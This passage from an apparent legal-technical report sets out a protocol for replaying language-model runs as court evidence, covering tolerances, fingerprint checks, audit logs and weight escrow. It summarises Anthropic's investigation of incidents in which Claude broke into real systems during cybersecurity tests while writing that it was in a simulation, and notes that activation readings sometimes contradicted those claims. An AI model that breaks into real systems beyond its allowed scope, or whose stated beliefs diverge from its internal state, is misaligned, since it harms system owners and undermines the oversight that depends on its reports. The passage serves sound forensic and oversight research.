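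The protocol must set the tolerance before anyone sees the disputed result. Otherwise the expert could widen it until the reply passed. The protocol must also state what happens if the runs disagree. Only the six bf16 runs count towards the fingerprint check, since fp32 replays may not match fingerprints from a bf16 server. If each bf16 run had an independent 1% chance of failing on a genuine reply, at least one of the six would fail about 6% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since all six runs use the same text and weights. Requiring only five of the six to pass would avoid rejecting a genuine reply because of one chance failure.

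The expert also keeps a log of every known difference between the original run and the replay.

| Original run on 1 March | Replay | How the expert deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, changing batch sizes | 1, 4, 8 and 16 | Reports the range of scores |
| Model wrote the reply token by token | Six runs in one pass, two token by token | Compares the two groups |
| bf16 | Six runs in bf16, two in fp32 | Reports the fp32 scores separately |
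| Standing instructions possibly read from a shared cache | Computed afresh | Tests the effect on control replies |
| No activation recorder | Recorder switched on | Runs some controls with and without it, and compares the next-token scores |

Every run goes into a hash-chained log when it starts, before anyone knows its result. Otherwise, an expert could run twenty replays and report only the eight most convenient. Crashed runs stay in the log with a short explanation.

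If the controls behave as expected, all six bf16 replays pass the fingerprint check, and all eight probe scores are well above the threshold, the expert can report that the recorded text, run through the sealed weights, gives activations consistent with those of 1 March. The expert can also report that the probe's result doesn't depend on the batch size or number format. To address authorship, the expert runs the seed test on the scores from the same replays.

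If the controls pass but the disputed reply fails, the records for that reply are incomplete or wrong. Someone may have edited the text, or the provider may have steered the model without logging it or sent the request to a faulty server. The expert should investigate the mismatch and not present the probe's scores as a reading of the original run.

Few real cases would have signed fingerprints. Without them, the expert can still use the controls to show how accurate replays of this model usually are, but can't directly check the replay of the disputed reply. The expert would have to rely on the records being complete, and should say so in the report.

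### Who runs the replay

Each side can hire its own expert to run the whole protocol on an open-weight model, but the provider of a closed model has to load the weights itself or give someone else access. Anthropic's investigation of its own cybersecurity incidents shows both the strengths and weaknesses of leaving the protocol to the developer.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. It described them as closer to operational failures because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and acknowledged that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what it wrote.

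The first search had also missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

The September assessment relied mainly on the transcripts. Anthropic read Claude's actions and written reasoning, stopped the transcripts at chosen points to question Claude, and edited the transcripts to see whether Claude would act differently. Anthropic trusted the written reasoning and the answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

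Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, described its surroundings as simulated at 234 points. At 44 of these, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions of its activations suggested that the environment was real. In describing the method, Anthropic didn't explain whether the activations were recorded or replayed, or how closely a replay would match the original. The omission does little harm here because the readings were only supporting evidence, but a plaintiff's lawyer would ask about it immediately.

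The full transcript would not be enough to replay that incident, because the software condensed the context at around action 870 and again at around action 1,690 of 1,881. Readings taken from Claude's answers to the investigators' questions come from new runs, not from the incident.

Anthropic's record gives some support to developers who want to run their own replays. The company had the right weights, knew how its systems worked, and published conclusions that reflected badly on its own model. But the case also shows that a developer's early account can get a lot wrong without any intention to mislead, and preparing records for an outsider exposed a gap. A provider facing a large damages claim would have a stronger motive to stop looking once it had a convenient answer.

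Under its agreement with METR, which has an initial term of eight weeks, Anthropic is providing transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and letting employees share confidential information. Anthropic has also published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that anyone can check Anthropic's interpretation of it. An outsider could not recompute an activation from the transcript or from interviews with employees, so a neutral expert in a lawsuit would also need access to the model.

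The expert doesn't need to take away a copy of the weights, which providers consider among their most valuable trade secrets. The provider can load the sealed files on a machine at its own premises while the expert watches, checks the hashes, supplies the control texts and keeps the log. The expert can leave with only the fingerprints, the probe scores and the log, under a court order that limits who may see them. The control results also guard against a provider inventing numbers, because its staff would not know which texts contained faults.

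The security objection is harder to answer because each extra copy of a frontier model's weights is another target for thieves, and a stolen copy could run without the provider's safeguards against misuse. This is a strong reason not to send the weights to an expert's office, but a much weaker reason to refuse a supervised replay on an offline machine that the provider controls.

The arrangement still requires the provider to exist and cooperate. An escrow agent, a neutral company that holds property until agreed conditions are met, could keep encrypted weights and server software and release them on a court's order. This would have helped with Character.AI, but it creates another copy to protect. To limit that risk, the decryption key could be split between the provider and a court-appointed trustee, with a second copy of the provider's share in case the provider closes.

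Escrow also fails if the deposited files don't work. Model weights can match their original hash and still be unusable in five years because nobody kept the right compiler or a compatible GPU. The escrow agent should run the model on a set of control texts when it receives the files, and store the resulting fingerprints with them. A later expert could run the same texts before examining any disputed reply, to check whether the restored system still behaves like the one the provider deposited. Scanlon (2026), in *Investigation of large language models, GenAI, and proprietary AI systems*, calls for research into how providers should disclose evidence to investigators, and a standard test of this kind would be a sensible place to start.
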